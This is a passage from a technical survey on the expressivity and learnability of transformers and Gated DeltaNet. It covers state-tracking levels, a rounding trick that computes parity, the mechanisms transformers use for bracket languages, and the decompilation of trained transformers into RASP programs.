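- **Self-reference** (soluble, the property called solvable in the last section): `x = x + 5`, wrapping round at some maximum. Repeating an update can now cycle through states forever. Parity is the case `x = x + 1` with only the values 0 and 1.
- **Reference** (general finite): `x = y`, which makes it possible to swap variables. This level includes S5.

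The level a transformer can reach depends on its numerical precision. With a fixed number of bits, softmax transformers can represent everything in the write-once level and nothing beyond it. If attention can compute its sums more precisely, they can also represent part of the overwriting level. The proof uses C-RASP, a programming language for describing transformers. With log precision, they can't get beyond the self-reference level if TC0 differs from NC1, and nobody knows whether they reach all of it. Transformers with average-hard attention do reach all of it.

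Gated DeltaNet can represent all four levels when write strengths go up to 2, but only the levels up to overwriting when they are capped at 1, which keeps the eigenvalues nonnegative. According to the theorem of Grazzi and colleagues, the model with the lower cap should have been unable to represent self-reference, at least for parity.

### A cycle made by rounding

The StateBench paper, as the hierarchy paper is also known after its benchmark, gives a counterexample, which its researchers developed with the help of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every number in the network is a multiple of 1/25, and the network rounds each product to the nearest one. The key is (−3/5, 4/5) and the write strength is 1, so the update multiplies the state by

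(1/25) × [16 12; 12 9],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. In exact arithmetic this matrix removes the part of the state along the key, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. Its eigenvalues are 0 and 1.

Suppose the state starts at (9, 8), in units of 1/25. The products for the first coordinate are 16 × 9/25 = 5.76 and 12 × 8/25 = 3.84, which round to 6 and 4 and add up to 10. The products for the second are 4.32 and 2.88, which round to 4 and 3 and add up to 7, so the new state is (10, 7). In the next update, the products for the first coordinate are 6.4 and 3.36, which round to 6 and 3 and add up to 9. The products for the second are 4.8 and 2.52, which round to 5 and 3 and add up to 8, so the state returns to (9, 8).

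| Updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | (9, 8) | (9.6, 7.2) | (9.6, 7.2) | (9.6, 7.2) | (9.6, 7.2) |
| With rounding | (9, 8) | (10, 7) | (9, 8) | (10, 7) | (9, 8) |

The difference between the coordinates alternates between 1 and 3, so a threshold shows whether the number of updates was odd or even. If a 0 in the input sets the write strength to zero and leaves the state unchanged, the network computes parity. A second version of the construction rounds to two decimal places.

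The theorem of Grazzi and colleagues is still correct under its assumption that the network multiplies all the matrices exactly and rounds once at the end. Under that assumption, the state settles. The proof doesn't cover a network that runs step by step, because such a network rounds as it goes. The paper's discussion contradicts its own proof by describing nonnegative Gated DeltaNet as limited to the overwriting level. The model's exact level is unknown.

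This trick doesn't work for Mamba, because the cycle above depends on mixing two coordinates and each coordinate in a diagonal network changes on its own. Multiplying by a nonnegative number, adding a constant and rounding all preserve the order of two numbers. A string of 1s repeats the same update, so each coordinate can only keep moving in the direction of its first change until it stops. The old limit on parity therefore still holds for diagonal networks with step-by-step rounding, but not for DeltaNet.

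Rounding also affects what transformers can compute. Some fixed-precision transformers can go beyond the write-once level when they add up the terms of attention from left to right in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

### What the trained models did

StateBench is a set of synthetic problems at the four levels. For the main experiment, the team trained networks of 275 million parameters from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000, 250 times the longest in training. The table compares the results with what the theory allows at unlimited length.

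| Level | Softmax transformers | Gated DeltaNet, write strength up to 1 | Gated DeltaNet, write strength up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once | Possible, but failed on long sequences | Possible, and perfect to 64,000 | Possible, and perfect to 64,000 |
| Overwriting | Partly possible, but failed on long sequences | Possible, and perfect to 64,000 | Possible, and perfect to 64,000 |
| Self-reference | Unknown at log precision, and failed on long sequences | Partly possible, and perfect to 64,000 | Possible, and perfect to 64,000 |
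| Reference | Impossible if TC0 ≠ NC1, and not fully learned even at training lengths | Unknown, and failed beyond 256 | Possible, but held only to about 2,560 |

The transformers' failure on write-once problems is striking because the task is easy. Every assignment to a variable in these sequences repeats the variable's original value, so a model only has to find one of them. A transformer without position information began to fail as soon as sequences passed the training length. Another, which used the common method of rotary position embeddings, worked up to about ten times that length. A transformer can represent a solution that works at every length, so a limit on representation can't explain this failure.

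For the reference level, the theory predicts the direction of the results but not the lengths. Allowing a wider range of write strengths helped a great deal, as predicted. Gated DeltaNet with the wider range can represent a solution for all lengths, but it didn't learn one. Transformers did not fully learn even the training lengths, which a limit on unbounded inputs does little to explain.

The team also measured sensitivity, which it defined as the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could alter the final result. The median was 0.08 on the two easier levels and about 0.75 on the two harder ones. Among reference problems, the more sensitive ones were harder, in line with Hahn and Rofin's work on parity. But sensitivity can't explain why Gated DeltaNet was perfect on self-reference though not on reference, because the two levels are almost equally sensitive.

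Models trained on ordinary text did much worse. The team tested several small models and two 7-billion-parameter Olmo models, one a hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet layers with the wider range. They wrote each problem in six formats and kept each model's best score. All but the smallest transformer did well on write-once problems. On overwriting, the 7-billion-parameter models reached only about 90%, then declined as the problems got longer. On reference problems, every model performed at chance at every length, including the hybrid, which in theory can solve them all. The wording also mattered, since small models were nearly perfect on some write-once problems but near chance on the same problems rewritten as spreadsheet instructions.

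The study's four proprietary models, all from September 2026, were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They did well on the first two levels but fell to chance on self-reference and reference once inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Because these are reasoning models that can write out intermediate steps, their failure isn't evidence for limits on a single forward pass.

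### Does the trained network use rounding?

Nonnegative Gated DeltaNet passed the self-reference level on sequences of 64,000 assignments. The earlier theorem rules out tracking a cycle only when products of real numbers are exact, so the model may have tracked one with an algorithm that uses rounding. Its success therefore does not prove that it found a shortcut in the data.

The existence of a rounding solution doesn't show that the trained networks use one, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. The StateBench paper doesn't report examining their activations. The construction uses multiples of 1/25 or 1/100, while real models use binary floating-point numbers. Its two states differ by one unit in the last place, so a small disturbance could knock the network out of the cycle. Backpropagation ordinarily ignores the effect of rounding, so training can't directly steer the weights towards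 such a cycle. In the parity experiments of Grazzi and colleagues, DeltaNet with nonnegative eigenvalues scored 0.017, so training didn't find a rounding solution for that network, if one was available.

The data may well contain a shortcut. Each self-reference problem was made from a reference problem by replacing every copied value with the increment that gives the same result. If a swap would have changed a variable from 10 to 37, the new version adds 27. When 10 and 37 are the only possible values, adding 27 can only produce 37, so a model could read the answer from the latest increment without knowing the variable's history. That would turn the task into overwriting, which nonnegative Gated DeltaNet can represent exactly. With up to 16 variables and new values arriving during the sequence, many increments would be ambiguous, so the shortcut may explain only part of the success.

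Counting is another candidate mechanism. The limit on parity applies only once the count needs more bits than are available, and 16 bits are enough to count to 64,000. But Gated DeltaNet can't add to its state along a key without erasing a little of what is already there, so its count would drift. It would also have to compute a remainder at the end, which Grazzi and colleagues describe as hard to learn.

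Some fairly easy experiments could distinguish between these explanations. Running the trained network at higher precision should break a rounding cycle but leave a shortcut or a count largely intact. Changing the order of the arithmetic, for example by combining several updates before applying them to the state, should have the same effect. To test for the shortcut, a researcher could choose increments that lead to values not seen elsewhere in the sequence. A network that relies on the latest increment would then fail even on short inputs.

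## Matching brackets: when a construction is mistaken for the mechanism

Shuffling five objects can produce only 120 orders, so a network that tracks the shuffles needs only 120 states. Tracking nested brackets can take far more states, because deeper nesting means more open brackets to remember. In "([]{})", for example, the last bracket is correct because the first one is still open.

A Dyck language is the set of strings in which brackets of k types match correctly. With two types, "[()]" is in the language and "([)]" is not. The depth at any position is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The standard way to process such a string is with a stack, a list that changes only at one end. Each opening bracket goes on top, and each closing bracket removes the top one, which must be of the same type.

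Researchers usually train networks to predict the next bracket. An opening bracket of any type may come next, but the only closing bracket that can be correct is the partner of the bracket on top of the stack. Most experiments therefore measure accuracy on closing brackets. Many also limit the depth to a maximum D, partly because English sentences rarely nest clauses more than three deep. Two types and a maximum depth of 4 allow only 31 possible stacks, while 20 types and a maximum depth of 10 allow over ten trillion.

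### How the stack hypothesis arose

Hahn's limit for hard attention covers Dyck languages as well as parity. When nesting is unlimited, no hard-attention transformer can recognise them, even with one type of bracket. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, nonetheless trained softmax transformers on them. (This is a different Ebrahimi from the one behind the 2026 parity experiments.) The networks had two layers, four heads per layer and about 1.6 million parameters. After training on strings of up to 50 brackets of two types, the better version got 93% of strings of 76 to 100 brackets entirely right, compared with 88% for an LSTM.

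In this version, the second layer's attention was almost all-or-nothing. In "([])", for example, the "]" closes the inner pair and leaves "(" on top of the stack, and one head at "]" attended to that "(". The team called a network compatible with a stack if its highest attention scores at closing brackets pointed to the right places. This network was perfectly compatible on strings of the training lengths, but on longer strings compatibility and accuracy fell together, with a correlation of about 0.9 or more. The team concluded that the network's computations resembled those of a stack.

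The other version lacked a special symbol marking the start of the string. It was nearly always right on strings of 40 to 50 brackets, even though its attention was almost never compatible with a stack. It did badly on longer strings, so stack-like attention could still have been a sign of a good solution. But Ebrahimi and colleagues did not intervene on the attention in either network.

*Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) then gave a two-layer construction that predicts the next bracket for any fixed maximum depth. The first layer computes the depth. Its head attends evenly to all brackets so far, counting each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1, so at position i it returns the depth divided by i. The feed-forward stage and layer normalisation turn this value into a point on a circle, at a different angle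 for each depth.

The second layer finds the top of the stack by looking for the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. Any later opening bracket at that depth would have to follow the closing of this one, so the most recent is always the one still open. The score that position i gives to position j is

20D² × (depth vector at i · depth vector at j) + j/n + 2 × (1 if j is an opening bracket, 0 if not).

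When D is 10, an opening bracket at the right depth scores at least 2,002, and every other bracket scores at most 2,001. The term j/n breaks ties in favour of the most recent bracket.

Yao and colleagues wrote that their construction explains the attention Ebrahimi's team had seen. They had proved that a two-layer transformer can work this way, and their experiments showed that transformers can learn the task. Accuracy on longer strings stayed above 94% for every combination of up to 128 bracket types and depths of up to 15. They also correctly predicted that a position code of the form i/n would help with longer strings. But these experiments measured only accuracy, not whether the networks used the construction.

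The paper contained a second mechanism, a hard-attention construction with D + 1 layers. Each layer cancels the innermost matched pairs so that the next layer can match the brackets around them. Hahn's limit doesn't apply to this network because the nesting depth is bounded.

### The balance condition

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, asked what all good solutions have in common. They studied two-layer transformers with a "minimal" first layer, whose output at each bracket depends only on that bracket's type and depth, so the second layer has no direct information about position.

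Let o be the first-layer vector of an opening bracket and c the vector of its closing partner. Let x and y be the vectors at any two closing brackets that leave something open. The balance condition is

(o − c)ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (x − y) = 0,

where W_K and W_Q are the second layer's key and query matrices. It requires the gap between the scores of o and c to be the same whichever closing bracket the network is predicting from.

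The proof repeats part of a string, an idea from the pumping lemma, which is a standard tool for showing what finite automata can't do. Once a pair of brackets has closed, it doesn't affect what may come next, so inserting more such pairs into a string must not change the prediction. Suppose each inserted pair adds a small vector u to the second layer's attention output (ignoring the softmax denominator, which normalisation removes). After β insertions, the output is v + βu, where v comes from the rest of the string.

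For example, let v be (1, 0) when "(" is on top of the stack and (−1, 0) when "[" is, and let u be (0, 0.01). After 10,000 insertions the outputs are (1, 100) and (−1, 100). Layer normalisation scales both to length 1, which reduces the distance between them from 2 to about 0.02. With enough inserted pairs, the network can't distinguish the two stacks, so one of its predictions must be wrong. It can be right at every length only if u is exactly zero.

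The two brackets in a pair must therefore cancel. If the opening bracket gets twice the attention weight of its partner, the partner's value vector must be twice as long and point the opposite way. The value vectors are the same at every position the network predicts from, so the ratio of the weights must be the same too. Under softmax, a fixed ratio of weights means a fixed difference between scores, which is the balance condition.

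Wen and colleagues proved that any network of this kind whose predictions are optimal at all lengths must satisfy the condition, provided that layer normalisation has no added constant and no value vector becomes zero after its mean is subtracted. Conversely, they showed that a network satisfying the condition can make optimal predictions if its first-layer vectors are sufficiently distinct and its feed-forward stage is powerful enough. The feed-forward stage in their construction has six layers, whereas real networks usually use two.

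### A solution with uniform attention

If W_K and W_Q are zero, every score is zero, so the balance condition holds. Softmax then spreads attention evenly over the string. Such a network can still predict brackets perfectly, because it can store the entire stack in a single vector.

The first layer computes depth, as in the construction by Yao and colleagues. In the second, each combination of type and depth has its own direction in the value vectors. An opening bracket adds 1 in its direction and its partner subtracts 1. After "([{}", the sum is

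+"(" at depth 1, +"[" at depth 2, +"{" at depth 3, −"{" at depth 3.

The last two terms cancel, leaving only the brackets that are still open. The current depth is 2, so the feed-forward stage reads the entry for depth 2, finds "[" and predicts "]" as the closing bracket. Uniform attention returns an average rather than a sum, but layer normalisation removes the effect of the string's length. The construction needs a start symbol because otherwise a string and the same string written twice would give identical averages.

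There is no sign in this network's attention that it is matching brackets, but the network keeps a more complete record of the stack than the construction by Yao and colleagues, which retrieves only the top. Wen and colleagues also trained networks with attention fixed to be uniform, and these reached over 99% accuracy.

### Attention in trained networks

For their main experiments, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head transformers of width 50 on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum nesting depth of 4. All the transformers predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly. Their attention patterns changed with the random starting weights, the learning rate and the position encoding, and most did not look like a stack, though the paper doesn't report how many did. It measures how much two networks' patterns differ by summing the squared differences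 between their attention weights on the same string.

| Second-layer attention on one 16-bracket string | Average difference between two networks |
|---|---|
| Standard first layer, with position code | 2.20 |
| Standard first layer, no position code | 2.27 |
| Minimal first layer, one version | 0.24 |
| Purely random attention | 2.85 |

The attention patterns of networks with a standard first layer, trained on the same data to nearly the same accuracy, therefore differed almost as much as random patterns do. This is strong evidence against expecting one standard pattern, but weaker evidence that stack-like attention is rare, because the two teams used different tests. Ebrahimi and colleagues checked where the highest score fell and could look in four heads, whereas Wen and colleagues compared every weight of a single head. A head's highest score could be in the right place even if most of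 its weight was spread elsewhere.

The networks with a minimal first layer can't settle the question either. In "()([]", both copies of "(" have the same type and depth, so the second layer must give them equal attention at "]", although only the later one is still open. Strictly stack-like attention is therefore impossible in such a network. The construction by Yao and colleagues avoids this problem because its first layer also passes on each bracket's position.

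Bracket tasks can also have solutions that give different answers. *Patterning* (2026) describes transformers that learn to classify strings of parentheses as correct or incorrect. The training data leave out strings such as "))((", which have as many opening as closing parentheses but are wrongly nested. Some networks learn to check the nesting and others learn only to compare the two counts, depending on architecture, regularisation and starting weights. The two groups agree on all the training data and differ only on the omitted strings.

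Wen and colleagues next tested whether balance predicts performance on longer strings. They measured each network's accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 brackets and its balance violation, which is the size of a matched pair's effect relative to the output for a short string. Among networks with a minimal first layer, larger violations correlated with lower accuracy. They also trained networks with an extra penalty for changing their predictions when matched pairs were added at the front of a string, which reduced the violations and raised accuracy on long strings.

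The correlation disappeared when the team used incomplete strings, in which some brackets never close, although the penalty still helped. The penalty also directly trains the whole network to ignore matched pairs, so it is not a clean test of balance in the attention scores.

The theory doesn't guarantee a correlation in networks like these. Wen and colleagues proved an approximate version of the condition for strings of a fixed length N, in which the trace left by a pair must shrink in proportion to 1/N. But the theorem applies only if the network is nearly right on every possible string, including the least likely. For the language in their experiments, at the shortest length the theorem covers, the average error would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰, which no trained network comes close to achieving.

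### What a single component can show

Wen and colleagues also proved a more general result about interpreting individual weight matrices. A randomly initialised transformer with four times as many layers as a given small transformer, and somewhat greater width, will with high probability approximate the small one once the right weights are set to zero. In the proof, some of the large network's layers do the computation, and the rest are pruned so that they pass their input along almost unchanged.

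Since the idle layers can be placed anywhere, any chosen matrix can be in one of them. Two pruned networks can then share that matrix and still compute entirely different functions, so inspecting that matrix alone can't tell them apart. The theorem proves only that such pairs exist, not that ordinary training produces them, so a matrix in a trained network may still be informative.

Attention patterns in a trained model can pose a similar problem. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to copy its input of brackets, which it did with over 96% accuracy. Heads in some layers attended mainly to closing brackets or to one type of bracket, which looks like parsing, but copying requires no parsing. Each layer adds its output to its input, so a bracket's identity can reach the final layer without attention.

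These results concern methods that examine one part of a network in isolation. Wen and colleagues say the results don't contradict work that reconstructs the circuit of a particular model. The theorem about single matrices doesn't apply to interventions such as activation patching, whose outcomes depend on the whole network.

### Interventions on bracket networks

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, ran the intervention that the earlier work lacked. They trained two-layer, one-head transformers on strings with 20 to 40 types of bracket and maximum depths of 10 to 18. At closing brackets, the second layer put about 98% or more of its attention on the top of the stack. In the harder versions of the task, blocking that one link lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for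 a random link.

A network that stores the whole stack as a sum would also fail the first test, because blocking the link would remove the top bracket from the sum. The concentration of attention and the small effect of random links are better evidence that these networks look up one bracket. A sharper test would block one bracket of a matched pair at the current depth. In "()[{}", blocking ")" would leave a summing network with both "(" and "[" recorded at depth 1, while a network that looks up the top of the stack should be unaffected.

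The larger number of bracket types may explain why attention looked so different from what Wen and colleagues saw. The summing construction needs a separate direction for each combination of bracket type and depth. The language in Wen and colleagues' main experiments requires 8 directions. The languages Sharma and colleagues used require at least 200, but their networks were no more than 64 numbers wide. This explanation is only a guess, because a denser code might still fit. Training otherwise identical networks on increasing numbers of bracket types would test it.

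Sharma and colleagues also found that probes could read depth from the network's final activations, yet removing the directions the probes used had almost no effect on accuracy. Removing the corresponding directions from the second layer's queries and keys reduced attention to the top of the stack by about 0.8 or more. This fits the construction by Yao and colleagues, in which the network uses depth to direct attention and mostly no longer needs it by the end. The construction therefore seems roughly right for these networks. But one training run with different starting weights reached similar accuracy with the specialised attention in the first layer instead.

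A language model trained on ordinary text seems to combine the two approaches. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied Pythia-1B, citing Wen and colleagues as a reason to identify its circuit by intervention. They assigned roles to 26 of its 144 attention heads and feed-forward stages. Early and middle layers maintain a record of the stack, and later heads read the required bracket type from it. The record is a sum with one term for each level of the stack, much like the vector in the uniform-attention solution. It occupies 24 dimensions, and removing these from the output of the components that write the record lowered accuracy on closing brackets from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random sets of 24 dimensions left accuracy at 58% to 63%.

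Even interventions can mislead when they target one component at a time. The eight heads in Pythia-1B's first layer partly duplicate one another, and removing all of them did far more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) starts instead from a network trained on brackets and extracts a short program from it.

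### What a necessary condition can exclude

The mistake in the bracket case was to treat a match between a construction and some attention patterns as an explanation. A construction is one example of a mechanism and doesn't rule out others.

The balance condition supports a stronger inference because it covers every optimal network of its kind, including those whose algorithms nobody has thought of. No network in this class that works at every length can use a mechanism that lets matched pairs leave a lasting trace in the second layer's output. A researcher can check for such a trace without knowing the algorithm, by inserting matched pairs and measuring how the output changes. But many mechanisms satisfy the condition, and passing the check doesn't favour any one of them.

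How much the balance condition excludes also depends on the assumption of a minimal first layer. Wen and colleagues argue, correctly, that dropping this assumption can only add solutions, so their claim that many solutions exist also holds for ordinary transformers. But the added solutions may use position and need not satisfy the balance condition. A researcher who finds that an ordinary transformer violates the condition therefore can't conclude that the model will fail on long strings without first checking what its first layer passes on.

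## Reading programs out of trained transformers

In the work on brackets, researchers started from a construction and looked for signs of it in a trained network. Researchers can also start from the trained weights and translate them into a program that a person can read. This requires a programming language whose basic instructions are the operations a transformer can do in one step.

### RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced such a language, RASP, in 2021. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) compares it to an assembly language for transformers. Every variable holds one value for each position in the input. A program can apply a function to each position separately, as a feed-forward stage does. It can also move information between positions with two instructions that together act like an attention head. `select` compares each position with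 the earlier ones and marks the pairs that pass some test, and `aggregate` averages a variable over the marked positions. Programs can't contain loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

This program finds which of two symbols is more frequent:

```
everything = select(all positions so far)
share_a    = aggregate(everything, 1 if the token is a, else 0)
share_b    = aggregate(everything, 1 if the token is b, else 0)
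output     = a if share_a > share_b, else b
```

At the end of "abbab", the shares of a and b are 0.4 and 0.6, so the output is b. This is the one-layer majority computation from the first section, and it uses the same weights at every input length.

Most earlier tools converted programs into weights. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) describes Tracr, a 2023 compiler that turns a RASP program into transformer weights by encoding each selection in an attention matrix. Researchers can use the result as a test case, since they know its mechanism in advance. ALTA, a 2024 compiler, added loops. Transformer Programs, from 2023, are modified transformers with discrete attention, which makes them easy to convert into code after training. None of these tools recovers a program from an ordinary trained transformer.

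### Short programs and longer inputs

RASP can express some operations that a transformer is unlikely to learn. Halving a position number, for example, may need different position vectors for every input length. Zhou and colleagues therefore defined a restricted version, RASP-L, whose programs can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one but can't do other arithmetic on positions.

They conjectured that a transformer trained until it is nearly perfect will probably generalise to longer inputs under two conditions. A short RASP-L program must solve the task at every length, and the training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits the data but fails on longer inputs. In their experiments, transformers generalised to longer inputs when they counted upwards, sorted, found the most frequent symbol or copied strings without repeated tokens. The transformers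 did not generalise on addition, parity or copying strings with repeated tokens, for which the team could find no short program.

Zhou and colleagues also changed the outcome by changing which program the task required. Transformers did generalise on parity when they wrote out the running parity with each bit's position labelled. But intermediate steps lowered accuracy on the most-frequent-symbol task, because computing them took a more complicated program than the task itself.

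RASP-L has no full formal definition, so it is hard to prove that no RASP-L program solves a given task. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a stricter dialect, C-RASP, which Yang and Chiang had introduced that year. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, add and subtract counts, and test whether one count is at most another. To find the most frequent symbol, for example, a program counts the a's and b's and tests whether the number of b's plus one is at most the number of a's. No C-RASP program computes parity, since no instruction tests whether a count is odd. Huang and colleagues added limited information about position, so that a program can also look at nearby tokens or check whether a position is odd or even.

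They then proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. For each length n, this learner considers the transformers that are correct on every input up to length n/2 and picks one that is close to the simplest. Simplicity here means few layers and heads, small weights, low precision and little attention to distant positions based on position alone. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then for all sufficiently large n, every transformer the learner picks is correct on inputs up to length n, twice the length it was fitted to. The proof gives no practical estimate of how large n must be, and it doesn't cover gradient descent.

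The paper proves that no C-RASP program exists for copying arbitrary strings or for addition, using another game between Alice and Bob. A C-RASP program sorts positions into a fixed number of groups, whatever the length of the input. Alice holds the first half of an input of length 2N and only has to send Bob a total for each group, which takes a number of bits proportional to log N. But copying N random symbols needs about N bits. Unlike the one-layer limit for induction, this argument works for any fixed number of layers. However, it applies only to networks that use position in these restricted ways, and ordinary transformers can represent more.

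The theorem doesn't prove the stronger claim often made for the conjecture, that transformers generalise to longer inputs on *exactly* the tasks with short programs. It leaves open whether the learner could still succeed at twice the training length on a task without a program. The evidence that transformers fail to generalise on such tasks comes mainly from experiments. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on up to 150. Of 17 simple formal languages, they found programs for 13 and proved that the other four had none. The transformers generalised only on the 13 with programs, and results on eight algorithmic tasks also matched the predictions. All these tasks are in TC0, so the failures could not have been predicted from the circuit limits.

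The approach has held up fairly well. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account its researchers know of, though it also lists remaining problems. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard formalism for studying transformers of the kind used in language models.

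Correctly predicting a transformer's behaviour does not show which mechanism produced it. Zhou and colleagues suggested, as a plausible explanation, that transformers tend to learn the shortest program that fits the training data, but they did not claim that trained weights resemble a compiled program. In the proof by Huang and colleagues, the learner succeeds because it has only finitely many algorithms to choose from and longer inputs eventually rule out each wrong one, but several correct ones may remain. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) casts doubt on whether a short program even makes a task easy to learn, because a large transformer with random starting weights is likely to mix many computations together chaotically.

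### Translating weights into a program

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, by Xinting Huang, Aleksandra Bakalova and colleagues, tests for such programs directly. Its method rewrites the whole network as a very long program and then shortens it.

The first step is difficult because a transformer adds different kinds of information into one vector, starting with token and position at the input. The method keeps the parts separate, as variables in a new dialect called D-RASP. An attention score between two positions then splits into four terms, which relate token to token, token to position, position to token and position to position. Multiplying out the weights, much as Elhage and colleagues did for attention-only models, gives one matrix for each term. Their rows and columns stand for tokens and positions, so a person can read the matrices. A head's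 output also splits into an average of tokens and an average of positions. Unlike plain counting, D-RASP can reproduce the uneven attention of a real model because it uses softmax.

Layer normalisation complicates the extraction because it divides each vector by a number that depends on all the vector's entries. The method replaces this division with multiplication by a fixed number. If this doesn't change the network's outputs, the D-RASP program computes exactly the same function as the network.

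The program is enormous because every route through the network becomes a separate variable. In a model with four heads per layer, each variable can bypass the heads or go through any one of them, so attention multiplies the number of variables by five. The method also tries to split each feed-forward stage into functions of one variable each, which doubles the number. Two variables at the input therefore become 20 after one layer and 2,000 after three. In the fourth layer, each head needs a line for every pair of these 2,000 variables, which comes to four million lines per head and 16 million for all four. The whole program has 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer model, compared with 56 for a one-layer model.

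The second step, causal pruning, removes as much of this program as possible. Each connection gets a trainable gate that, when closed, replaces the connection's signal with a constant. Training balances keeping the outputs close to the original network's against closing as many gates as possible. It also tunes the fixed numbers that stand in for layer normalisation. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the method first prunes connections between whole components, then expands the surviving ones into routes, and finally prunes the separate terms of each attention score.

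In the last step, the method tries to replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "attend to the same token" or "attend to the previous position". It accepts a replacement if the program's predictions still mostly agree with the network's. When nothing in the library fits a matrix, the method makes the matrix sparser and its entries closer to whole numbers, and a person has to interpret the result.

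The team counts a decompilation as successful if a program agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs of up to 150 tokens. The program agrees on an input if its predictions match the network's at every position the network was trained to predict, even where the network is wrong.

### The recovered programs

The team trained small GPT-2-style transformers on 11 algorithmic tasks and the same 17 formal languages, using inputs of up to 50 tokens. For each task, it kept the model that did best on longer inputs.

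| Tasks | Generalised to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were parity, addition and copying with repeats.

On the task of finding the most frequent symbol, the 56-line and 16-million-line programs shrank to the same three lines. The first line averages the tokens seen so far, which gives each symbol's share of the input. The second uses these shares as scores for the output, ignoring special symbols such as the start marker. The third applies softmax. This is the RASP program above, extended to the whole alphabet, and it matches the one-layer network on 99% of inputs.

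For the task of copying strings without repeats, the method recovered the two-layer induction circuit as a program that agrees with the network on 94% of inputs. It did not require anyone to pick out the attention heads by hand. The program describes the computation at every input length, while circuit-finding methods usually describe one template at a time.

When tokens could repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens could not, the mechanism changed during training. At step 3,300, a model matched the current and previous tokens separately and added the two scores. By the end of training, it combined three neighbouring tokens into one joint representation and matched on that. Accuracy on longer strings was almost the same at both points (99.8% and 99.7%), so behavioural tests would not have revealed the change.

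The bracket languages had only one type of bracket, so a network needed to know the depth but not which bracket was on top of a stack. For a maximum depth of 4, the recovered program attends evenly to the whole string and compares the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start symbol. It allows another opening bracket if opening brackets outnumber closing brackets by less than four times the number of start symbols, which means the depth is below 4 because there is always exactly one start symbol. The program allows a closing bracket if more brackets have opened than closed.

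The models for depths 2 and 12 gave opening and closing brackets unequal attention. Under Wen and colleagues' balance condition, this imbalance should hurt accuracy on long enough strings, but both models were at least 97% accurate on strings of 101 to 150 brackets.

Different random starting weights often led to the same program. Ten models trained on the most-frequent-symbol task reduced to seven different pruned networks but only one program, because a program doesn't specify which head carries out a step.

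### How much the successes and failures show

Any transformer of this type whose layer normalisation can be made linear has an exact D-RASP program, however complicated its computation is, so calling a recovered program "RASP" doesn't imply that it is simple. The results show that the program can be short. The team chose D-RASP to represent softmax attention faithfully, and proved that a restricted version of it, with rounded numbers and no position variable, computes exactly the same functions as C-RASP.

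The library of simple operations could also have biased the results, since people filled it with operations they expected to find. But it supplied only a minority of the steps in the published programs, about a third of the attention and output matrices and a fifth of the feed-forward functions. A person had to interpret the other steps from their inputs and outputs, so how readable a program is depends partly on the reader. Replacing parts with simple ones also reduced accuracy somewhat. Two of the published programs, for counting upwards and for an interleaved majority task, ended at 86% and 80% agreement, although both had been above 90% after pruning.

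A program that matches the network's outputs perfectly is sufficient to explain them, but it may leave out part of how the network computes them. Pruning favours the shortest program, so if a network computed the answer in two redundant ways, the method would probably keep one and discard the other.

The failures are harder to interpret. Among the algorithmic models, nearly every failure came at the first step, making layer normalisation linear. The experiments therefore largely found a link between generalising and tolerating this change, which could have causes other than short programs. Two short mechanisms, the two-layer circuit for Markov chains and the uniform-attention solution for brackets, rely on normalisation to cancel a scale factor that varies with the input. A network that ran either of them exactly as constructed would probably fail this test.

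The team answers that the assumption tends to hold for models that generalise, which are the ones that should contain short programs. That is reasonable practical advice, but it isn't evidence for the conjecture, because it assumes the conjecture is true. As a more useful check, the team pruned the failed models again with their original layer normalisation in place. Most still needed a large share of their connections to reach 90% agreement, which suggests that their computations really were more tangled, at least at the level of heads and feed-forward stages.

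The models for depth-3 and depth-4 brackets show why a failed extraction doesn't prove that no program exists. Changing a 4 to a 3 in the depth-4 program gives a short program for depth 3. The depth-3 network was 100% accurate on the longest test strings, yet the method could not decompile it. The network may have used that program in a form the method couldn't handle, or it may have learned something else. The team accepts that the method can miss a short program, but considers this uncommon. It regards the failures on models that don't generalise as a finding about transformers.

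One of the other failures fits the theory better. The language {0,1,2}\*02\* consists of strings in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. Huang and colleagues had proved that an equivalent language has no C-RASP program, and the new method found none in the trained network. But the network was 100% accurate on longer inputs, where the conjecture predicts it should fail. The decompilation team suspects that its test strings were too easy, because the last symbol other than 2 is usually near the end of a random string and a network can find it without looking far back.

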